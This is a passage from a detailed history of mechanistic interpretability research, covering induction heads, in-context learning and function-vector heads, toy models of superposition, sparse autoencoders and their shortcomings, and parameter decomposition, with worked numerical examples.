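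With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding the model to understanding a huge linear regression or a database. Every step in the calculation is understood, but nobody could keep all of it in mind.

### What a second layer adds

A head in the second layer reads a residual stream that contains the outputs of the first layer's heads. Those outputs can affect the second-layer head's queries, keys or values, and the team named these cases Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition.

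In V-composition, one attention head moves information that an earlier head has already moved. If each head copies information from the previous token, the information travels two tokens forward. The pair acts like an extra head whose attention pattern is the product of the two original patterns. Elhage and colleagues called such pairs virtual attention heads and thought they might matter in large models, but removing their contribution from a two-layer model made little difference.

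Q-composition and K-composition change which tokens the later head attends to. In a one-layer model, the attention from one token to another depends only on those two tokens and their positions. With K-composition, it can also depend on what came before the attended token. In the two-layer model, K-composition mainly produced what the team called induction heads.

### An induction head worked by hand

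A tokenizer might split the text "Mr Dursley met Mr D" into "Mr", "D", "urs", "ley", "met", "Mr" and "D". The model has to predict what follows the last "D".

1. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it. It copies that earlier token into the residual stream, in a part of the space that does not interfere with the current token.
2. A head in the second layer, the induction head, builds its keys from these copies. The key at each position therefore describes the token before it.
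3. At the last position, the induction head builds its query from the current token, "D". The query matches any key that also describes "D".
4. The induction head attends to the matching position and copies the token there, which raises that token's logit.

| Position | Token | Token described by the key | Score for the query "D" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | none | 0 |
| 2 | D | Mr | 0 |
| 3 | urs | D | 5 |
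| 4 | ley | urs | 0 |
| 5 | met | ley | 0 |
| 6 | Mr | met | 0 |
| 7 | D | Mr | 0 |

The scores are invented. Softmax gives position 3 an attention weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 6) = 148.4 / 154.4, or about 0.96. If the output-value circuit adds 6 to the logit of any token that receives full attention, "urs" gains about 5.8, which multiplies its odds by more than 300. Once "urs" is in the text, the same two heads match it to the earlier "urs" in the key at position 4 and predict "ley".

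A one-layer model can sometimes imitate this, but only if it learned during training that "urs" often follows "D". The induction circuit doesn't rely on that, because it uses what followed the token earlier in the current text. Elhage and colleagues tested this by repeating a sequence of random tokens, where ordinary statistics about language are useless, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights also supported this explanation, since in every induction head both the part that matches tokens and the part that copies them had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues.

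Olah later reported that a software error had distorted the team's diagram of which heads worked together. The induction heads were still connected to the previous-token head, but two of them also relied on a head that attended to the last several tokens.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked the explanation in two-layer models by replacing the attention scores of real heads with idealised ones. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance that the model lost without its previous-token head. For the induction head, matching one token recovered about 65%, and matching two tokens in a row added another 10%. These rules leave about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained, which may partly come from the looser matches between similar tokens that Scherlis also observed.

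The same behaviour can also come from a different circuit. In OpenAI's GPT-2, the Anthropic team saw evidence that one head finds an earlier copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. This circuit depends on the model storing positions in the residual stream, which Anthropic's models did not do. The difference complicates the claim of universality, since heads in two models can behave alike but work differently.

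### An abrupt change during training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether these heads matter in larger models. They proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, the ability of a language model to make better predictions by using earlier parts of its input, without any change to its weights. To measure it, they used the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token:

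in-context learning = (loss at the 50th token) − (loss at the 500th token).

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) studied 34 transformers. These included small models of one to six layers, with and without feed-forward layers, and six larger models of 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models' weights were too hard to interpret directly, so the paper defined an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one earlier in the sequence, and make that token more likely as the next prediction.

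In-context learning appeared suddenly in every model with more than one layer, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss between early and late tokens rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability late in the text as near the beginning. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall training loss showed a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, showed none of these changes.

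Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change. They looked at how it affected the model's predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the family name Dursley appears many times. After the change, the model was much better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" the first time the text mentions Mrs Potter. An induction head would cause this error because "Dursley" had come after "Mrs" both times before.

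Timing alone could be misleading, because models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. A coincidence in timing was also less surprising in the large models, because the team had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each, compared with 200 of each small model.

### Moving the change and removing the heads

To test the connection, the team made induction heads easier to build. They changed the key at each position to a mixture of its own key and the previous one:

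new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁,

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. When s is close to 0, the key describes the previous token, so a single head can do the matching without help from another layer. If induction heads caused the improvement, it should now appear in one-layer models. It did, and in two-layer models it came earlier than before. This shows that the ability to match on the previous token is enough to produce the improvement in small models, but a large model might still rely on other mechanisms too.

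The most direct evidence came from ablation, which means removing part of a model to see what changes. Olsson and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero while keeping the attention patterns of later heads fixed. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. Removing any one of most other heads increased measured in-context learning, apparently because it damaged ordinary prediction and left more for in-context learning to contribute.

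The team carried out more than 50,000 of these ablations, but none on the larger models, because the cost grows faster than the size of the model. In models with feed-forward layers, in-context learning might also come from interactions between those layers and the heads, so removing heads alone gives a less certain answer. The team graded its own evidence accordingly:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
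|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For the large models, the case rested partly on examples. In the model with 13 billion parameters, the team found heads that copied random sequences and also matched more abstract patterns. One attended to the matching words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another was tested on invented lines, each followed by a number that stood for the type of line. For "January bird", it attended to "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal, rather than to "grey bird", which only shares a word. About 65% of its attention went to the correct positions.

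These heads suggest that the rule "find the same token and copy what followed" can become "find something similar and copy something similar". Olsson and colleagues could not trace how the heads did this, and a few chosen examples cannot show how much in-context learning works this way. They also argued that the mechanism was probably the same in small and large models because the measurements looked alike. The most plausible alternative they named was that other combinations of heads, of which large models have many more, might form at the same moment and together matter more than these heads.

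### Later evidence about copying

The narrower claim, that induction heads copy repeated text, has held up well. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in all eight small open models it examined, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Removing a feed-forward layer at the same depth harmed copying at least as much as removing the strongest induction head. Copying therefore does not depend on the heads alone, as the 2022 team had warned.

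*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment similar to the altered keys. The models in it had a separate, built-in mechanism for copying. On short repeated sequences, they had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they copied better. Models apparently develop many induction heads for copying, and fewer when another mechanism does it.

Others have studied how the heads develop. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) reports that models began copying reliably from the context after about 38,000 weight updates, even when they had seen different numbers of tokens by then. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), researchers deepened a four-layer model by duplicating layers during training. The twelve strongest induction heads in the finished model all descended from four heads in the original.

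An induction head also does not have to match tokens exactly. If "Mr" has appeared twice in a text, followed by "D" both times, simple counting gives "D" a probability of 1 and every other token 0. Older language models avoided such extremes by adding a small amount to every count. With ten possible tokens and 0.1 added to each count, the probability of "D" becomes 2.1 / 3 = 0.7. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can match contexts loosely, and shows that it can add such amounts by attending partly to a marker at the start of the text. The proof does not establish how far large trained models use the circuit in this way.

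### Function vectors and few-shot learning

The wider claim about in-context learning has held up less well, partly because the term has two meanings. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions improve later in a text. Most researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several examples of a task and the model must continue the pattern. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo", which no head can copy because the word is not in the prompt.

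Other researchers proposed a different mechanism for such tasks in 2023 and 2024. They found that certain heads produce a function vector, which represents the task. Adding the vector for "give the opposite" to a model's activations can make it produce opposites even when the prompt contains no examples of them. To find these heads, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for one task. Then they shuffle the answers in a new prompt so that its examples no longer show the task, insert one head's average output, and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes.

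In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads on each measure. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But heads that scored highly on one measure also tended to score well on the other, so an ablation experiment that removes induction heads may also remove some function-vector heads. Researchers may then wrongly attribute the damage to the loss of induction heads.

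Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and also did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning badly, while removing the induction heads hurt it about as little as removing random heads. In the smallest model, the two groups mattered about equally.

This seems to contradict earlier ablations by Crosbie and Shutova, who found that removing the top induction heads significantly worsened performance on a range of language and pattern-recognition tasks, according to *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026). Yin and Steinhardt saw a similar effect until they accounted for the overlap. They also repeated the 2022 measurement, the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, and found that induction heads affected it more than function-vector heads did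 in models above 345 million parameters. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from measuring different things.

The two kinds of head may still be related. Yin and Steinhardt tracked models during training and found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw none change in the opposite direction. They speculated that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

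Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested part of this idea by training a model in a way that rewarded copying less. They left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair that had already appeared in the text, which removed 31.7% of the tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A third model, trained with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out, reached 93.5%, so having fewer tokens in the loss did not by itself explain the drop.

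The model with little copying still learned from examples in the prompt. On 34 tasks that require answers beyond copying, it scored 19.5% on average, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples shared the correct answer, it outscored the ordinary model, 22.1% to 15.1%. The abrupt change never appeared in its training, but its ability on these tasks emerged at about the same time as the ordinary model's.

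This is good evidence that few-shot learning does not depend on the sudden appearance of induction heads. The model still had some induction heads, though they were fewer and weaker, so the result does not show that they are unnecessary. Şahin and colleagues also based their main results on a single training run for each model, but a comparison of larger models showed similar trends.

Some of the abstract heads described in 2022 may belong to another group. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found heads that copy whole words or phrases by meaning, in parallel with heads that copy single tokens. The meaning-based heads are responsible for tasks such as translating words. When the researchers removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

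Function-vector heads also involve more than one mechanism. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, selected heads that responded to the examples in a prompt and found that some supported the correct answer while others worked against it. In one model with 410 million parameters, removing the opposing heads raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%. Removing both groups left the average support for the correct answer almost unchanged because their effects cancelled out. An ablation that appears to change nothing can therefore hide large effects in opposite directions, so any study that removes heads in groups calls for caution.

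*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still uses induction heads as a case study and says the mechanism is more complex in larger models. The explanation of the two-layer circuit remains the most secure result, because researchers derived it from the weights, tested it on random text and confirmed it by replacing or removing parts of the circuit.

### Where the ideas came from

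This step relied mostly on linear algebra. Path expansion multiplies out a product of matrices into a sum, and the test for copying uses eigenvalues. Other machine learning researchers had already derived the same set of paths through a transformer while studying what such networks can compute, and Elhage and colleagues did not claim that the mathematics was new. The Anthropic team's contribution was to use it to explain what particular heads do.

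The team took its goal from a comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled program. The forum post *transformer circuits* quotes the team's aim of turning language models into "human-understandable computer programs". Path expansion helps by translating weights in unlabelled spaces into tables about tokens. The comparison fits the induction circuit especially well, because that circuit follows a short general procedure. One-layer models are closer to enormous lookup tables, so the comparison fits them less well.

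Elhage and colleagues also built on earlier studies that had mapped attention patterns in language models and linked some heads to grammatical relations. Previous-token heads were already known. The new work differed mainly in trying to follow the whole calculation from tokens to predictions. The name "induction head" comes from inductive reasoning, which infers from past cases what will happen next.

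The term "phase change" comes from physics, and Olsson and colleagues compared the transition to melting ice. They also compared thermodynamics to the smooth laws that relate a model's loss to its size, and the study of individual particles to the study of circuits. Statistical physics connects thermodynamics to the behavior of particles, and they hoped that induction heads would help connect those smooth laws to circuits. The comparison suggested a direction for research, but none of their calculations used equations from physics.

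Biology played a smaller part than in the vision work. Olsson and colleagues compared their indirect approach to that of a neuroscientist who watches a brain develop, studies patients with injuries or disturbs brain function in animals. They likened removing a head to knocking out a gene, and they quoted the comparison with biological species that *Zoom In* had used to explain universality. These comparisons helped explain the experiments, but machine learning researchers were already removing parts of networks, as Morcos and colleagues had done in 2018. Unlike *Zoom In*, neither paper credits a neuroscientist with a method. Comparisons between induction heads and human memory came later.

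Goals and planning came up in this research only because some AI safety researchers feared that in-context learning might work through a learned optimiser inside the model. Olsson and colleagues reported no evidence of one, and they had found that induction heads were a simpler explanation in small models.

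## Superposition and sparse dictionaries, 2022 to 2025

Anthropic's researchers had explained induction heads in models without feed-forward layers, which contain a transformer's neurons. To explain models with these layers, they had to deal with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Their leading explanation for these neurons was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. Nobody could check this in a trained network because its true features are unknown. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by inventing the features themselves and examining how a very small network stored them.

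### A network with too little room

The network receives a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. It has to reproduce the list after squeezing it into a layer with only m dimensions:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The table of weights W turns the n numbers into m numbers, and Wᵀ, the same table turned on its side, turns them back into n. Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. If two columns are perpendicular, neither feature disturbs the other. Training minimises

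L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the first sum runs over the training examples and Iᵢ, the importance of feature i, sets how much its errors count.

In the invented data, each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. High sparsity imitates real features, most of which are usually absent. For instance, few photographs contain a dog's ear.

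In one experiment, a network had 5 dimensions in which to represent 20 features, each 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always present, the network gave each of the five most important features its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and dropped the other 15. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap, and the less important features overlapped first. A version without the final ReLU never stored features this way, however rare they were.

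### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, the network has one dimension for two equally important features. Each feature is present with probability p = 1 − S and, when present, has a value distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

It can share the dimension by storing the features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. The outputs are then

x′₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), x′₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

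If only x₁ is present, the outputs are x₁ and 0, which is exactly right. Errors occur only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². If the values are 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each output is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The squared errors add up to twice the square of the smaller value. For two uniform random numbers, the average square of the smaller one is

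∫₀¹ m² · 2(1 − m) dm = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6,

so the expected loss from sharing is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

The network can instead give the whole dimension to the first feature and output a constant for the second. It then reconstructs the first feature exactly. The best constant for the second feature is its mean, p/2, which makes the expected squared error equal to that feature's variance. The average of the second feature's square is p/3, since ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/3, so the loss is p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

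Sharing is better when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4. Dividing by p and rearranging gives 7p/12 < 1/3, or p < 4/7.

| p | Loss from sharing | Loss from storing one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.098 |

The ReLU makes this possible. Without it, the model would also output −x₁ for the second feature when only x₁ is active. Sharing would then give a loss of 2p/3, which for every value of p is higher than the loss from storing one feature.

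At p = 4/7 the two losses are equal, but the better weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues compared such solutions for features of different rarity and importance and mapped which one was best. They then trained ten networks at each point on the map. The trained networks fell into the same three groups: those that ignored the extra feature, those that gave it the whole dimension, and those that stored both features in superposition. The boundaries between the groups looked sharp.

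The 4/7 threshold applies only to the two solutions compared here. Slightly larger weights would slightly reduce the loss from sharing, so a trained network would switch at a somewhat higher p. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case without biases exactly and found that some transitions are gradual. He also found another solution, in which both features point the same way and the network outputs their average for each. In the example above, this solution has exactly the same loss as storing one feature.

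Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research independently reproduced the main results. Redwood's team also found that the map looks quite different when another nonlinear function replaces the ReLU, so the exact boundaries are a poor guide to other networks.

### Triangles, pentagons and absolute values

With more dimensions, the features arranged themselves in regular shapes. To describe these, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself:

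Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)².

Wᵢ is the direction for feature i, Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. If three features have directions of length 1 that point to the corners of a triangle, 120 degrees apart, each feature's dot products with the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The squares add up to 1.5, so each feature has 1/1.5 = 2/3 of a dimension, and the three together use two dimensions.

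In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the fraction of a dimension used by each feature clustered around a few values. Many features formed opposite pairs (1/2), and others formed triangles (2/3), tetrahedra (3/4) or pentagons (2/5). Arranging the features resembles the physics problem of how repelling electrons spread out on a sphere. The team thought this geometry might be partly a quirk of the toy model, because real features differ in importance and rarity.

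Which features share a dimension depends on how often they occur together. The networks tended to use perpendicular directions for features that appeared together and opposite directions for features that never did. This fits the earlier suggestion that InceptionV1 could mix cars with dogs with little interference because few photographs contain both.

Because a network also has to compute with its features, the team trained networks to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact answer takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, the networks computed approximate answers for more than 20. Some neurons served a single feature and others in the same layer served several, as researchers had seen in real networks.

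Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Their main evidence that it does was that the model fitted what researchers already knew. For example, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific and therefore rarer. Such facts give the model only modest support, because it was designed to explain polysemantic neurons.

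Work on the board game Othello tested the assumption that networks store features as directions. Researchers had trained a transformer on the game's moves, and a linear classifier could not determine from its activations whether a square was black or white. This seemed to contradict the assumption, but Olah predicted that the network was using different features. Neel Nanda then found that it stored whether a square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear classifier could detect this, and editing those directions made the network play legal moves for the altered board. The result supports the assumption, but it does not show that the directions outnumber the neurons.

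### How a sparse autoencoder works

*Toy Models of Superposition* described three ways to deal with superposition: train models without it, work out the features of an ordinary model afterwards, or combine the two. Penalising the toy networks' activations removed superposition but raised their loss. A language model that stores facts about thousands of obscure people probably gains a lot from superposition, so removing it could make the model much worse. Most researchers chose to work out the features afterwards, which leaves the model unchanged.

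Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

encoder: c = ReLU(Mx + b)

decoder: x̂ = Mᵀc = Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ |cᵢ|.

Here x is a vector of the language model's activations and x̂ is its reconstruction. Each row fᵢ of M is the direction of one learned feature, and cᵢ is the strength of that feature in x. M usually has more rows than x has dimensions. The second term of the loss pushes most of the cᵢ to zero, and a larger α makes this push stronger. Every row has length 1, which stops the autoencoder from reducing the penalty by making the rows longer and the cᵢ smaller.

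The loss involves the same trade-off as Olshausen and Field's, but their program had to search for the best coefficients for every image patch. The encoder computes the coefficients in one step, which makes the method fast enough to use on millions of activation vectors.

In the triangle example, the rows of M are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and there is no bias. If the model activates only the first feature, with strength 2, then x = (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, the ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (2, 0). The autoencoder has recovered the active feature, one of three, from two numbers. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, then x = (0.5, 0.87) and the encoder gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the right features at half their strength. As in the toy model, the method depends on overlapping features rarely occurring together.

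After training, a person or another language model has to name each feature by reading the passages that activate it and guessing what they have in common.

### From invented data to Claude

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge first tested whether a sparse autoencoder could find known features. They generated data from twice as many features as dimensions, then matched each true feature with the most similar learned one and averaged the similarities. The autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly, even when its dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. This slightly surprised them, because the autoencoder could have reconstructed the data well with the wrong features.

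Their results on a small language model were inconclusive. Dictionaries of different sizes learned quite different features, and Sharkey later suspected the team had not trained them long enough. The report also mentioned "very weak, tentative evidence" of more than 100,000 features in a model whose residual stream had 256 dimensions. Sharkey came to regret giving a number because many readers took it too seriously.

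Cunningham and colleagues got clearer results from two open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. To judge thousands of features, they used an automated test that OpenAI researchers had developed. GPT-4 read passages that activated a feature and described what the feature responded to. GPT-3.5 then used only this description to predict the feature's activations on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so a perfect score is 1.

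The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The highest-scoring feature was described as responding to "the number '5'" and, more weakly, to names and some nouns. On average, the learned features scored much higher than neurons, random directions or the components found by two standard statistical methods, but this advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared by the last.

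The team also changed features to see what happened. One feature responded to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next. In another test, the model read "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and had to supply "Bob". The researchers recorded the features for a version with Vanessa instead of Bob, and copied some of them into the original:

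x ← x + Σᵢ (c̄ᵢ − cᵢ)fᵢ,

where c̄ᵢ is the strength of feature i in the Vanessa version. Changing a few features moved the model's predictions most of the way to those for Vanessa. Principal components needed more changes for the same effect. This is better evidence than a good description, because a feature can have a clear meaning without affecting the model's output.

The dictionaries still missed a lot. When the team replaced the activations in one layer of the smaller model with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25.

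A few weeks later, Anthropic published a parallel study, *Towards monosemanticity* (2023), which decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. One of the model's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, according to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*. A person who rated features and neurons without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret.

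Researchers did not yet know whether the method worked only on tiny models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Their paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reports features that respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the dictionaries' training data contained only text. These features also respond to examples of a concept and to abstract discussion of it.

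Templeton and colleagues steered Claude by fixing a feature's strength at a chosen value. When they held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge far above its normal range, Claude described itself as the bridge. This confirms that the feature is related to the bridge and can affect what Claude writes. It is weaker evidence about the feature's ordinary role, because such extreme values do not occur in normal use.

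### What came through neuroscience and what through machine learning

The ideas of superposition and of features as directions both reached the circuits researchers through machine learning. *Toy Models of Superposition* traces superposition in artificial networks to work by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues on word embeddings, the vectors that language programs assign to words. Arora's group suggested that the vector for a word with several meanings, such as "bank", is a sum of vectors, one for each meaning. Gabriel Goh extended the idea to other kinds of network, and Olah's group later used it to explain polysemantic neurons. The idea that features are directions also owes much to word embeddings, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives approximately "queen".

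The argument that many features can fit into few dimensions comes largely from compressed sensing, a field of mathematics and signal processing. If at most k of n possible features are active at once, recovering them takes a number of measurements proportional to k log(n/k). With a million possible features and ten active at a time, k log(n/k) is only about 115. Elhage and colleagues used a known result from this field to put an upper bound on how much superposition their toy model could achieve. Compressed sensing methods are more powerful than a single layer with a ReLU, so a real network should achieve less superposition.

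Neuroscience served the toy model more as a comparison than as a starting point. The team discussed with the computational neuroscientist Dan Yamins how its results might relate to his field. *Toy Models of Superposition* also points out that neuroscientists use "distributed representation" for two different kinds of code. For example, four shapes in four colours make 16 possible objects. A brain could use four cells for shape and four for colour, so that each object activates two cells. It could also give each of the 16 objects its own on-off pattern across four cells. The second code resembles superposition, in which features outnumber neurons, because it represents eight shapes and colours with only four cells.

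Interpretability's debt to sparse coding is clearer. *Toy Models of Superposition*, Conjecture's report and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues all cite Olshausen and Field. In 2021, Olshausen, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen and Yann LeCun used dictionary learning on the residual stream of a transformer language model, and Cunningham and colleagues describe their own approach as similar.

By then, the method was no longer used only in neuroscience. Neuroscientists usually call it sparse coding, computer scientists call it dictionary learning, and mathematicians use another name. Conjecture's report cites work from signal processing alongside the 1996 paper. Elhage and colleagues noted that they were using the idea in reverse, to find features hidden in the neurons.

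The method spread quickly through personal contact. Trenton Bricken, the first author of Anthropic's 2023 paper, had commented on Conjecture's report and already studied how another kind of autoencoder learns sparse features. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) records that Bricken replicated the experiment at Anthropic. Sharkey finds it natural to see the field as a branch of neuroscience because of his own path into it. He estimates that the report saved other researchers between 0.1 and 4 months. This small head start suggests that others would soon have tried the same thing, since Elhage and colleagues had already named sparse coding as a natural way to find the features.

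### Dictionaries that do not settle

*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* lists several results that do not fit the idea that a network has a definite set of features. If it did, all dictionaries above a certain size should find the same features. One of the conflicting results is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. A feature for mathematics, for example, might become separate features for algebra, geometry and statistics. Researchers then have no obvious way to decide which dictionary has the right level of detail. Cunningham and colleagues had seen a hint of this problem in 2023. As they varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy and sparseness traded off smoothly, and no setting stood out as correct.

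Feature absorption is worse for anyone who wants to rely on a feature. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and "the word 'short'" as two perpendicular directions, and the word "short" activates both with strength 1. Using a separate learned feature for each direction adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single learned feature that points halfway between the directions can produce the same vector with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the combined feature, and the feature for "begins with S" does not activate on "short". A researcher who tested that feature only on other words would probably miss the failure.

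The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. Suppose an autoencoder has to reproduce the number 2 with a single coefficient c, and its loss is (2 − c)² + c. The loss is lowest at c = 1.5, not at 2. Researchers call this shrinkage, and it led to a series of redesigned autoencoders. A better penalty can correct the strengths, but splitting and absorption raise the harder question of whether sparseness picks out the features the network uses.

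*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) raised doubts about how autoencoders are evaluated. It reports that measures of autoencoder quality are broadly similar for trained transformers and for transformers with random weights, across model sizes and layers. One likely reason is that a random network still gives the same word similar vectors each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. A high interpretability score may therefore partly reflect patterns in the text. Experiments that change a feature and observe the output are less prone to this problem.

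The most influential setback was a practical test in 2025, when Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A simple linear classifier trained on the model's activations did better than classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features, including on kinds of request that were missing from the training data. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Sharkey regards this publication as the point when dissatisfaction with the method became a crisis.

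Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that this was the wrong test. A classifier needs labelled examples of something researchers already want to find, while a dictionary can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. This is a fair point about exploring a model, and Sharkey grants that work on sparse dictionaries is still making progress. But defenders who make this argument give up part of the original ambition, which was to find the model's own features. If the dictionary contained those features, a classifier built from them should have done nearly as well.

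Gaps in a sparse dictionary matter for safety. Elhage and colleagues had hoped to list every feature in a model so that researchers could check, for example, that no feature for deception takes part in certain circuits. Researchers cannot be sure of this if the dictionary leaves out part of the activations or if its features fail to fire on some words.

### Decomposing the weights instead

Sharkey and others have proposed to decompose a network's weights rather than its activations. In parameter decomposition, researchers look for components that add up to the original weights, each of which performs one part of the computation. Here is a very small example:

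| Weights | | = | Component A | | + | Component B | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | | 3 | 0 | | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | | 0 | 0 | | 0 | 2 |

For the input (1, 0), the output is (3, 0) with or without component B, so B plays no part in processing it. In a language model, one component might store the fact that the sky is blue. Removing that component should not change the model's output on a sentence about tax law.

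Many sets of components add up to the same weights. The method chooses among them by favouring sets in which each component is simple and only a few are needed for any one input. It then defines a feature, a term that had lacked a definition, as a property of the input that activates a particular component.

The components must add up to the original weights, so the method cannot produce ever narrower ones as freely as a dictionary can. In principle, this should prevent splitting and absorption. It also ensures that the components leave nothing out, although a component may still be too complicated to understand. Sharkey conceded in 2025 that the existing methods were not scalable or robust enough to show that these advantages hold in practice. In 2026, Cammarata also challenged the need for a dictionary, arguing for a return to single neurons.

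Even with a perfect list of features, overlap between their directions can make circuits hard to trace by creating accidental connections. Suppose the directions for "bridge" and "tax law" have a dot product of 0.2, and a later feature has a weight of 5 on the "bridge" direction. That feature then also has a weight of 0.2 × 5 = 1 from "tax law", although the two are unrelated. With millions of features, such connections could hide the useful ones.

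In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general. The difficulty is smaller for a single prompt. If the text does not mention tax law, the tax law feature is inactive and its accidental connection contributes nothing. Anthropic turned to attribution graphs, which trace how a model produces one output, mainly to avoid interference weights.

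## Tracing computation in large language models, 2025 to 2026

Sparse autoencoders gave researchers millions of candidate features in large language models, but a list of features does not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) connected the features with attribution graphs, which show which features influenced which others as a model produced a single token. Like a saliency map, an attribution graph explains only one prompt at a time, but it also shows the steps between input and output.

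### Building an attribution graph

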